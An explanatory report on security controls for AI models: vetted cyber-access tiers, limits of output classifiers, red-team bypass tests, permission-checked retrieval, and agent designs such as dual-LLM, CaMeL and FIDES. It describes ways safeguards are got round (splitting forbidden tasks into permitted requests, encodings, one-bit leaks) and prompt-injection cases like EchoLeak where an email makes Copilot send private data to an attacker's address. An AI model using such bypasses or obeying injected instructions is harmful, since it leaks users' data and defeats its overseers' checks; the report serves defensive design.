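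Anthropic divides security work into four categories to decide what to block. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), are dangerous but are also routine work for security professionals. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses include repairing known flaws. Anthropic intends the public filters to block the first two categories. They also block much of the third and some of the fourth, because the company keeps a "safety margin" of blocked requests that are probably harmless. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code, but not compiled programs, for flaws, because attackers are less likely than defenders to have the source code.

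OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while vetted users get more access. For biology, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after considering their biosafety and security controls.

### Who qualifies for more

Anthropic reorganised its vetting in October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October, each with access to the company's most capable models. They replace two earlier schemes, one of which, Project Glasswing, had given selected organisations access to Mythos models since April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* give the conditions:

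| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | identity check, usually a few days |
| Red Team Access | also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | organisations only | business verification, phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials, perhaps a few weeks |
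| Specialized Access | also tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank networks | a small group of verified organisations | review together with the US government |

Two days later Anthropic (2026) added a programme that sends models, engineers and threat research to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also began offering free security scans to open-source projects.

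### Fixed rules and estimates

Some parts of such a system give the same result every time, and others estimate:

| Part | What it settles | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and eligibility review | whether the applicant is genuine and has suitable work | human judgement |
| Login | whether a request comes with an account's credentials | fixed rule |
| Tier setting | which safeguards apply to the account | fixed rule |
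| Probe and classifier | whether a conversation contains forbidden work | statistical |
| The model's own refusals | whether to help with a request | statistical |
| Account monitoring | whether a pattern of use suggests misuse | statistical |
| Logging | what a reviewer can examine later | fixed rule |
| Revocation | whether an account still works | fixed rule, after someone decides to apply it |

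The fixed rules identify the account and what its tier allows, and only the statistical parts judge whether a particular request falls within that tier. The tier has to come from the account rather than from what the user types, especially since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Monitoring over time depends on records, and many companies don't want a supplier to keep theirs. The Cyber Verification Program requires customers to let Anthropic retain data, but Help Net Security reports an exception for organisations that already have approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention. The exception lasts until Anthropic introduces a system in which customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that the customer carries out any human review under this system by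 default. Review by the customer may catch an employee who misuses the model, but it is weak protection against an organisation that misuses it deliberately.

A developer can revoke access because it runs the model on servers it controls or supervises. Revocation cannot take back an attack program the user has already received, and it has no effect on someone who has stolen the weights.

### Why Bell–LaPadula fits poorly

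Bell–LaPadula is hard to apply to capabilities because it labels objects, and a capability is not an object. When a model works out an attack from public code and manuals, the join of their labels is also public, so it does not restrict who can see the attack. Nobody could have labelled the attack in advance, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. Someone would have to label it by its content as it appeared, which is the judgement the classifier tries to make.

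The weights are an object, so a company could label them Restricted. Withholding a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is equivalent. Clever wording can't defeat this fixed rule, but the rule also stops people from using the model for translation or ordinary programming. Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 is a compromise. No wording gives Opus the skills of Mythos, but a classifier has to decide which requests go to Opus.

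The join rule would also restrict the wrong things. If a vetted team used Restricted weights to find and repair a flaw, the repair would be Restricted too, and the team could not publish it, even though publishing repairs is a main reason for giving the team access. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for people to review. Customers get useful results from the restricted model without being able to direct it freely.

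The danger of a capability also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A trick that made a model reveal the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been highly dangerous, but the same trick today would give an attacker nothing new because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Labels still work for users' permissions. Anthropic's biology programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, so permissions for biology and penetration testing behave like separate compartments.

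### What an output filter cannot decide

A filter that reads only the model's output has a basic weakness, because the same message can take many forms. Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a theorem about semantic filters, which permit or block a text according to its meaning. Let P be the set of texts that the filter permits, out of all texts up to some maximum length. The argument needs three premises:

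- Encoding does not make a forbidden text acceptable. If x is forbidden and the user can decode g(x), then g(x) is forbidden too.
- The model can accurately apply any reversible encoding that the user describes.
- The user may know a decoding that the filter does not.

The theorem is that P must then be empty or contain every text. Suppose the filter permits a text p and forbids a text q. Some reversible encoding turns q into p. The model could have applied that encoding, and the user might know how to reverse it, so by the first premise p must be forbidden too. This contradicts the assumption that the filter was right to permit p. For example, a remark about late trains could be a coded answer to any question, and nothing in the remark itself would show it.

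Glukhov and colleagues call the second premise necessary, and they admit that real models may not meet it. Models make mistakes when they transform text, although a model that can run code makes fewer. In practice, an attacker also has to choose an encoding without knowing which texts the filter permits. The theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but not one that blocks most forbidden answers and few harmless ones.

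A related result, Rice's theorem, shows that no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but that the long struggle to detect malware shows how hard the task still is.

The theorem on outputs does not cover Fable's safeguards, because the classifier judges a whole conversation and the probe reads the model's activations. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions. They doubt that anyone could easily guarantee the reliability of activation-based methods, and note that a filter that sees both questions and answers still has another weakness.

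### Forbidden results from permitted answers

Several harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. For example, a malicious program may consist of functions that each have everyday uses. A user can request each function in a separate conversation, receive only permitted answers, and combine them herself. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. A filter may judge every answer correctly and still fail, because no single conversation reveals the purpose. Officials who classify documents have the same difficulty with compilations of unclassified facts.

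Even a filter that permits only two replies can leak hidden information. A user who can make the model choose between them according to a hidden answer learns one bit per request, so extracting a 1,000-character text at eight bits per character would take 8,000 requests. Only a filter that always permits the same reply would prevent this, and it would make the model useless.

Glukhov and colleagues note that, in practice, the user must know how the parts fit together, and a person who knows that may need little help. They conclude that developers have to assess the danger case by case.

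A test of Fable 5.1 supports both the argument and this caveat. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try to bypass the model's safeguards and reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. The testers spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible successes. One was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of the ten produced no working attack. The other four produced working attacks, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps.

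So people can assemble forbidden results from Fable's answers, at least if they are experts who already know what they are trying to build. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, but does not present this as a result. If it is right, the testers gained little from Fable.

### What filters and monitoring achieve

Defenders of filters can accept all of this and still argue that an imperfect boundary is worth having, because it can make attacks slower and more expensive and gives the company a chance to notice them. Trajectory Labs needed about 18 hours and 1,600 requests for each of its four working attacks. An ordinary customer who sent that many requests would leave a long record for monitoring to detect.

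The available measurements come mostly from Anthropic and testers it worked with. SC Media reports that a private bug bounty on the safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions and yielded no successful bypass. It also reports that Trajectory Labs exploited a Firefox flaw in a test that put Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8, using specially built software and five days of repeated attempts.

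For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers reached the top score on its test of harmful examples. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a testing company, got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic also runs an attacking model that can make up to 400 calls, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. These tests are harder than most that researchers have applied to learned authorisation, because the attackers adapt. However, they measure only the attacks that the testers thought of, and Anthropic, which built the safeguards, selected and published the results.

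Because some bypasses will succeed, it helps to know how much each one matters. Anthropic began work on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after an export control directive led it to add safeguards to Fable 5. The draft scores a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many kinds of task does it work?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
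- How easily can someone discover it?

Each bypass gets a score from 0 to 4, with 0 for one that offers an attacker nothing new. Anthropic says it has found no level 4 bypass of Fable 5.1. Such a scale would not be useful in a Bell–LaPadula system, where any forbidden access is a breach.

Another test compared the new tiers using Claude Opus 5.5. The model had to carry out ten simulated cyber operations with several stages each, and it made five attempts at each one. Help Net Security and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) give the results:

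| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The filters clearly separate the public from penetration testers. The boundary between the first two vetted tiers is less exact, since simulated attacks are reserved for Red Team Access but four of them succeeded under Defense Access. The test used only ten different operations, so all four successes might come from one that the filters handle badly. Red Team users completed 68 per cent of the attempts, compared with 67.6 per cent for the model without safeguards. The filters therefore made no measurable difference at that tier in this test, and safety there depends on approving the right people.

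### Stolen and shared accounts

Vetting establishes that an organisation was trustworthy when it applied, but after that, access depends only on the account. An intruder who takes over a Red Team account can use nearly all of the model's capabilities. Real-time blocks still apply to some activities, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

The phishing-resistant login that Punto Informatico lists for this tier stops a thief from collecting a password through a fake web page, but an employee can still lend out a session, and an intruder who controls the employee's computer can still get in. Monitoring might reveal a change in how the account is used, if there are records of earlier use to compare against.

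The risk grows with the size of the programme. If 1,000 organisations held such accounts and one in a hundred lost control of an account each year, unauthorised users would gain about ten accounts a year. A developer can reduce this risk by admitting fewer organisations, but that leaves more defenders without access.

Anthropic says that people who train a rival model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. The same method would weaken the monitoring of public accounts against mosaic prompts, because each account would need to make only a few innocent-looking requests. To detect prompts split up this way, the company would have to make another statistical judgement, about which accounts belong together. Anthropic has closed one route to distillation for new accounts with a fixed rule. Those that connect their own software to Claude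 can no longer edit the model's earlier replies while keeping its private reasoning. Existing accounts can still do so until future models are released.

### The cost of wrongful refusals

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose that one security conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that the classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 per cent of the blocks are mistakes. Vetting reduces these mistakes because many honest specialists no longer go through the strict classifier.

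Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting a very high error rate, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Harmful and useful research can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a toxic part of snake venom. In August the company rewrote the rules for the classifier that blocks questions and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

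Anthropic reports that users of its programming tool can expect about 60 per cent fewer computer security interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from allowing everyone to look for flaws in source code, so it does not show that the classifier became that much better at telling honest users from attackers.

Small organisations and individuals bear more of the burden. Help Net Security reports that individual researchers cannot get Red Team Access. Even basic defensive work can require an application. Anthropic classes incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, yet Defense Access now covers both, and a hospital under attack may not be able to wait a few days for approval. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can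 create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Access to restricted models helps defenders find considerable numbers of flaws, but turning those findings into security is harder. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 repairs released so far. The counts come from incomplete reports, and one repair may fix several flaws, but the gap is large. Anthropic says the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defenders who gain access to a restricted model also need people to check and repair the flaws it finds.

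## Retrieving only documents the reader may see

Documents are easier to restrict than skills, because a short program can compare a document's label with a user's clearance before the model reads the document. With retrieval, an organisation can keep D1 and D2 in a searchable store instead of in the weights. If the weights are public, a reply's label then depends only on the prompt and the context.

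### From stored files to an answer

Bhatt and colleagues describe the usual process for an assistant that searches a mailbox. With a permission check added, it has six steps:

1. The system builds an index. It typically splits each file into passages and records where each passage came from and who may read it.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, the list of numbers that represents its meaning.
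3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors.
4. A program checks which passages the user may read.
5. The system copies the best k permitted passages into the context, where k is a small number such as 5.
6. The language model writes an answer from them.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

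similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The highest possible score is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction.

Only the fourth step enforces the access rules. If the embedding model makes an error on a passage, Ann gets a poor answer but still doesn't get D2. The check has to come before the fifth step, because a system that copies D2 into the context and tells the model to keep it from Ann relies on a learned refusal.

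### Filtering before or after the search

The simplest way to add the check is to search everything, take the five best matches and discard those the user may not read. Suppose Ann asks how reactors are cooled, and the five best matches all come from reports in the Nuclear compartment. The filter discards all five and Ann gets nothing, although the sixth match is a public article that would have answered her question.

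If a user may see a share p of the passages, and permission is independent of relevance, the chance that the user may see none of the k retrieved passages is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The chance is likely to be higher for a question like Ann's, because documents on one subject tend to share a compartment.

The system can instead keep going down the ranking until it has five permitted passages. This always works if five exist, but it can be slow. If Cara may read one passage in 10,000, the system has to examine about 50,000 passages on average.

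Filtering before the search avoids empty results by ranking only permitted passages. However, large indexes rely on links between similar passages to speed up searches, and a search that has to skip most of the collection may miss relevant passages or take much longer. Designers can instead build a separate index for each label and search only those that the user's clearance dominates. This works well for an organisation that uses a few dozen labels, but less well for a company whose staff share files one at a time, because almost every file may then have its own list of readers.

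Filtering results after the search and keeping separate indexes both keep D2 out of Ann's context, but filtering requires trusting more software. The search program has to process vectors from every compartment, and Ann could infer from a short list of results that restricted documents exist, as with AC-LoRA's adapters. With separate indexes, the search can run as an ordinary subject at Ann's level, and the operating system can stop it from opening the Nuclear index.

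### Checking everyone who will read the answer

Checking the permissions of the person asking is not enough when the answer goes to somebody else, as in the email attack that leaked a revenue figure from Alice's files to Bob. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an assistant cannot reliably tell Bob's hidden request from a genuine one, since Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in the same words. The reliable difference is who will receive the answer, so they require every recipient to have permission to read every document the system retrieves.

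If D(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, the assistant may draw on

D(u₁) ∩ D(u₂) ∩ … ∩ D(uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are all the people involved. When Ben asks for a draft, the result depends on the addressee:

| Ben's draft is for | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| himself | D1, D2 and D3 |
| Ann | D1 and D3 |
| Cara | D3 |
| Ann and Cara | D3 |

The limit is a label made up of the lower of the two ranks and only the compartments both people hold. For Ben and Ann this is (Secret, {Crypto}). Under Bell–LaPadula, Ben would have to open a session at that level to write Ann a memo that used D1. The rule sets this level automatically, so he doesn't have to choose it.

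Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to shared documents. In their second attack, Bob hides an instruction in a text that he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it draws on files that only she may read, and Bob later reads the information in the revised version. To prevent this, the system has to check the permissions of everyone who can open the shared text. Bhatt and colleagues present both attacks as worked scenarios and do not measure how often they succeed against real products.

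If Alice reviews her drafts, the rule allows an exception in which the system may ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob cannot read. An assistant that sends emails without review must leave the document out. The request for consent should name the document, because in the original attack Alice approved the draft without recognising what the date meant. This kind of consent belongs to discretionary control, so Ben cannot use it to waive the label on D2.

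Recipients can change after the assistant has written the draft. Suppose Ben asks the assistant for a reply to Ann, the draft uses D1, and Ben then copies in Cara. The earlier check did not cover Cara, so the system would have to keep a list of the draft's sources and check them against the final recipients when Ben presses send.

The main objection to the rule is that much ordinary work involves telling outsiders things from internal files. A salesperson, for example, quotes a price from a list the customer may not open. Under the rule, the assistant must ask for consent each time, and people who see the same question fifty times a day tend to stop reading it. An organisation can reduce the number of questions by preparing files already approved for release.

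### When the permission records are wrong

The check enforces whatever permissions the organisation has recorded, and these are often wider than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains how this happens with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files and emails. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but people share sites with the whole company, create public links and leave old groups unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

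Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that he had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Although Zenity sells protection against this and he gave no numbers, his explanation is plausible. Companies could tolerate loose permissions when a curious employee needed hours to find anything, but an assistant searches everything in seconds.

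Filtering before the search makes an overshared file even easier to find. When Ann asks about the reactor, the filter removes all the correctly restricted reports. If someone has shared one report with everyone by mistake, that report stays in the search and may become the best match because the others are gone.

Permissions can also be out of date. An index usually holds its own copy of the access lists, because checking a million passages against the file server for each question would take too long. If the copy updates at midnight and Ben loses his Nuclear access at nine in the morning, he can keep retrieving D2 for 15 hours. A good compromise is to filter with the copy and then check the five selected passages against the file server, which takes only five requests.

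Material made from a document needs the document's restrictions too. This includes the passages and vectors in the index, since an intruder who obtains a vector can often work out much of the text behind it. It also includes summaries. Suppose the assistant summarises a folder containing D1 and D2 and saves the result as a new file. If the file takes its permissions from the folder it is saved in, Ann may be able to open it. The file's label should instead be the join of its sources' labels. In a company that uses access lists, its readers should be the people on every source's list.

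Long-term memory raises the same problem over a longer period. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a memory shared between Ben and Cara is a write-down whenever Ben works above her level. Even if Ben's memory is private, his assistant must keep any note about D2 out of drafts to Ann and stop using it when Ben leaves the Nuclear compartment. A system can do this only if each note records its sources. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, calls for memory that administrators can trace, correct, expire and audit. These requirements are sensible, but the proposal is not evidence that any product meets them.

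### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Microsoft had released a fix by 11 June (Willison, 2025). *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that there was no evidence criminals had used it.

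In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attacker's email evaded the classifier Microsoft had trained to spot injected instructions and got round Copilot's removal of links. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click anything.

Willison describes EchoLeak as an example of a familiar pattern, in which hostile text enters an assistant's context and causes the assistant to fetch private data and write it into a web address. A request to that address then sends the data to the attacker's server. He expects the same weakness in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out.

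A filter on the user's permissions would not have stopped this attack, because it drew on data that the victim's assistant was allowed to use. The all-recipients rule would not have stopped it either if the system counted only people as recipients. The system has to treat any outside web address as a recipient with no clearance, which is the star property applied to the assistant's outgoing traffic. Enforcing this requires labels that follow data through every tool the assistant uses.

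Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak left other ways for an email to make Copilot send out data. The same researchers, now at Cato Networks, described three on 3 December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. One used the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing search service then fetched. Another used addresses inside files that Copilot created, and the third used code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

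### The fault with confidential emails

A different Copilot failure, in early 2026, involved no attacker. An organisation that uses Microsoft 365 can label an email confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process it, even for a user who may read it. For several weeks Copilot Chat ignored such rules. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot Chat read and summarised labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox seems to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

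TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) dates the first customer reports of the fault to 21 January. Microsoft blamed an error in its code; the customers had applied their labels and set up their rules correctly. Microsoft began to release a fix in early February, but by mid-month it had not finished or said how many organisations were affected.

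The fault did not show one person's emails to another. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. A notice about the fault had appeared on an IT support page of NHS England, part of Britain's health service. NHS England said that only their authors could see the emails Copilot had processed, and that no patient data had been exposed.

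So the rule about what the assistant may process failed, even though the separate check on the reader worked. Information could still leak between users at the next step if a summary of a confidential email does not inherit the label, because the email's author may paste the summary into a message that the label would have blocked. The fault also shows that deterministic defences give the same result every time only if the code that applies their rules is correct, which is a reason to keep that code short and test it after every update.

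### Harmless documents that add up to a secret

Even when every document has the right permissions, a set of documents can need a higher label than any document in it. Database designers call this problem aggregation. For example, Cara might read three Unclassified documents, a notice about road closures, a job advertisement for welders and a delivery schedule for heavy water, and work out where somebody is building a reactor.

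These designers worked on the problem long before language models existed. When they could identify a dangerous connection in advance, they gave it its own classification label. For example, a navy might leave its lists of ships and ports Unclassified but give a Secret label to the table showing which ship will visit which port.

Some information is more sensitive in quantity. An intelligence agency's whole telephone directory reveals how the agency is organised, even though a single entry may be harmless. A database can count the entries each user has fetched and refuse further requests once the user reaches a limit.

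Databases that publish only totals have a related problem. Suppose a salary database refuses any question about fewer than five people. A user asks for the total pay of a team of ten, which is £520,000, and then for the total of everyone in the team except Dana, which is £468,000. The rule allows both questions, and the difference is Dana's salary of £52,000. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of earlier questions and refuse any new one whose answer could be combined with earlier answers to work out one person's salary. This check becomes harder as the record grows, and two users can defeat it by pooling their answers.

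Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989 for financial firms, access also depends on what the reader has already seen. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after reading them may not open a competing bank's files. This works because someone has sorted the clients into groups of competitors beforehand.

Language models make all of these methods harder to apply. Ordinary documents have no columns that a designer could check for dangerous connections. A collection of 5,000 files contains about 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion groups of three, so nobody can label every combination. A person would need weeks to read the files, but an assistant that summarises them all may find a dangerous connection without being asked. The model can also add facts from its public training data, so it may need only two documents to make a connection where a human reader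 would need three.

An organisation can still block the combinations it knows about. If the context for Cara's request already contains two of the three reactor documents, a program can leave out the third. The program must also keep a record of her earlier requests, or she can get all three by asking about one document at a time. For combinations nobody has foreseen, the organisation can require a person to review any summary of many files on a sensitive subject. Reviewers will miss some connections, and limiting the number of files a summary can draw on would remove much of the reason for using an assistant.

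### Labels written by people and by machines

A permission check can be exact in everything except the labels it relies on. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a proposal for company security, would have AI describe employees and documents in advance, because access decisions must be made faster than a model can study a file. The proposal acknowledges that these descriptions must be accurate. The access rule would be fixed, but it would rely on the model's estimates, so a confident mistake in a description could consistently give access to people who should not have it.

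The Pentagon is testing AI for the classification labels themselves. The trial that Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered on 5 October 2026 uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of Air Force tools. Executive Gov reports that the Air Force secretary must deploy a limited version within 180 days, by early April 2027, and that the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the work. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's only authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which first assign information a classification level. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the department was introducing the system to cope with a growing volume of classified material.

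Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, adds that hundreds of officials now make such decisions with outdated software, and that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The reporting gives no figures for the error rates the Air Force complained of or for ACME's, so it is too early to say whether ACME makes fewer mistakes than the officials.

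Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce the number of documents classified too high or too low. He also warned that a system might misclassify information faster than people do, and that faster declassification could give an adversary more information to piece together.

A useful trial would count labels that are too high separately from labels that are too low, because only the second kind of error exposes a secret. If one page in 1,000 received too low a label, the backlog would contain 140,000 such pages. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, experts would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen pages and find none with too low a label. Machine errors may also be more clustered than human ones, since a model that misinterprets a codeword may mislabel every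 page that contains it, whereas an official's mistake about one report affects only that report.

In the Bell–LaPadula model, a tool that can lower labels is a trusted subject. The safest arrangement would let the tool raise labels on its own but require a person to approve each reduction. That may be practical for new documents, but reviewing the backlog at one minute a page would take 2.3 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 people.

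## Privilege separation and data labels in AI agents

A permission check at retrieval controls which documents reach a model, but not what happens to them afterwards. Many assistants are now agents, meaning the model calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. Within a minute, an agent working for Ben might read D2, search the web and send Cara an email. Privilege separation limits the harm an agent can do by keeping untrusted text away from the part that can use tools. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call.

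### Least privilege and the OpenSSH monitor

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles for secure computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. A large program that always runs with an administrator's rights violates this principle, because an attacker who exploits a bug anywhere in it may gain all of those rights.

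OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, once used a process with administrator's rights both to check passwords and start sessions and to handle whatever strangers sent it. In 2003 Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how to split the program into an unprivileged process that handles network input and a small monitor that keeps the administrator's rights. The monitor answers only a fixed set of requests, such as whether a password is correct. An attacker who takes over the network process can send the monitor those requests but cannot read the password file. Engineers can then concentrate on getting the monitor right, and a bug in the rest of the program does less damage.

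An agent's rights are harder to set, because nobody knows its tasks in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights. By then its context may contain text that strangers wrote, which could distort a model's attempt to work out the new rights.

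### Planners that never read untrusted text

Willison applied privilege separation to language models in 2023 with the dual-LLM pattern. One model, the planner, has the tools but reads only trusted text, such as the user's request. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between them and stores it in variables, and the planner sees only the variables' names.

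Suppose Ben asks an agent to summarise his latest email and send the summary to his manager. The planner tells the program to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the variable that contains the summary. A hidden instruction in the email may corrupt the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger another tool, because the planner never reads the email.

The quarantined model corresponds to OpenSSH's network process. The planner holds the rights, as OpenSSH's monitor does, but it is a poor monitor because nobody can verify how it will behave. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a probabilistic trusted computing base. The pattern's security therefore depends on the ordinary program that keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

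An agent can follow a correct plan and still use a harmful value. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. When the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent carries out the right steps but sends the money to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks values as well as steps. Its planner turns the user's request into a program before reading any results. As the program runs, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks these records before the tool is called. For example, a payment policy could accept an account number only if it came from the company's own list of suppliers. As Girrens and Wang note, such policies can express more than labels can, but security then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

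Tool descriptions are another source of untrusted text, because outside suppliers may have written them and a planner normally reads them to choose its tools. ACE, a design by Li, Mallick and colleagues, first creates abstract tools, such as "find a flight", from the user's request alone and makes a plan with them, so a malicious description cannot influence the plan. The system then matches each abstract tool to an installed one and checks the plan before running it. The task fails if no installed tool matches.

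### How FIDES labels an agent's work

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that combines the dual-LLM pattern with labels. Each label is a pair. Its confidentiality part can be the set of people who may read the data, and its integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted. For data derived from two sources, the label is

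(R₁, i₁) ⊔ (R₂, i₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, i₁ ⊔ i₂),

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is untrusted if either source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and only Ben and Cara may read another, a summary of both is for Ben and Cara.

FIDES applies labels as the agent works:

1. The operator's instructions and the user's request start out trusted and public, unless someone gives them other labels.
2. Every tool result arrives with a label that depends on its source.
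3. When the planner reads a result, the label of its context becomes the join of the old label and the result's label.
4. When the planner proposes a tool call, the call and any arguments the planner wrote take the label of the context.
5. Ordinary code compares these labels with the tool's policy and blocks the call if they don't comply.

The default in the first step is unsafe for someone like Ben, whose request may itself contain a secret, so his requests should start at the level of his session.

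Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a tool with serious effects, such as one that makes payments, runs only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, a tool may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This policy limits what an agent can leak after a hidden instruction takes control of it, but doesn't prevent the takeover.

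If the planner read every result, one untrusted email would prevent it from making payments for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides any part of a result that would raise the context's label. It stores that part in a variable with its original label and passes the rest to the planner. For example, the planner may receive an email's arrival time but not its text. If the planner uses the variable in a later call, the program inserts the contents and their label. A policy can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

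The planner has two ways to use hidden text. It can inspect a variable, which reveals the contents and raises the context's label. It can also query a quarantined model about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. The planner can restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no.

### Ben's agent and D2

Suppose Ben's agent uses FIDES, with the clearances and compartments of the running example instead of reader sets. Suppose also that all the documents are trusted, so only confidentiality matters, and that Ben's request is Unclassified.

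| What the planner has read | Label of its context | New message to Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | (Unclassified, ∅) | allowed |
| Ben's request and D2 | (Secret, {Nuclear}) | blocked |
| Ben's request and the name of a variable that holds D2 | (Unclassified, ∅) | allowed, unless it includes the variable |
| Ben's request and a yes-or-no answer drawn from D2 | (Secret, {Nuclear}) | blocked |

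In the second row, the check blocks even a harmless message such as "See you on Tuesday", because any text the planner writes after reading D2 might contain part of D2. In the third row, the planner can write to Cara freely and can still use D2 through its variable name, for instance to save it to a folder at D2's level. If the planner tries to attach the variable to Cara's email, the program inserts D2 with its label and the check blocks the call.

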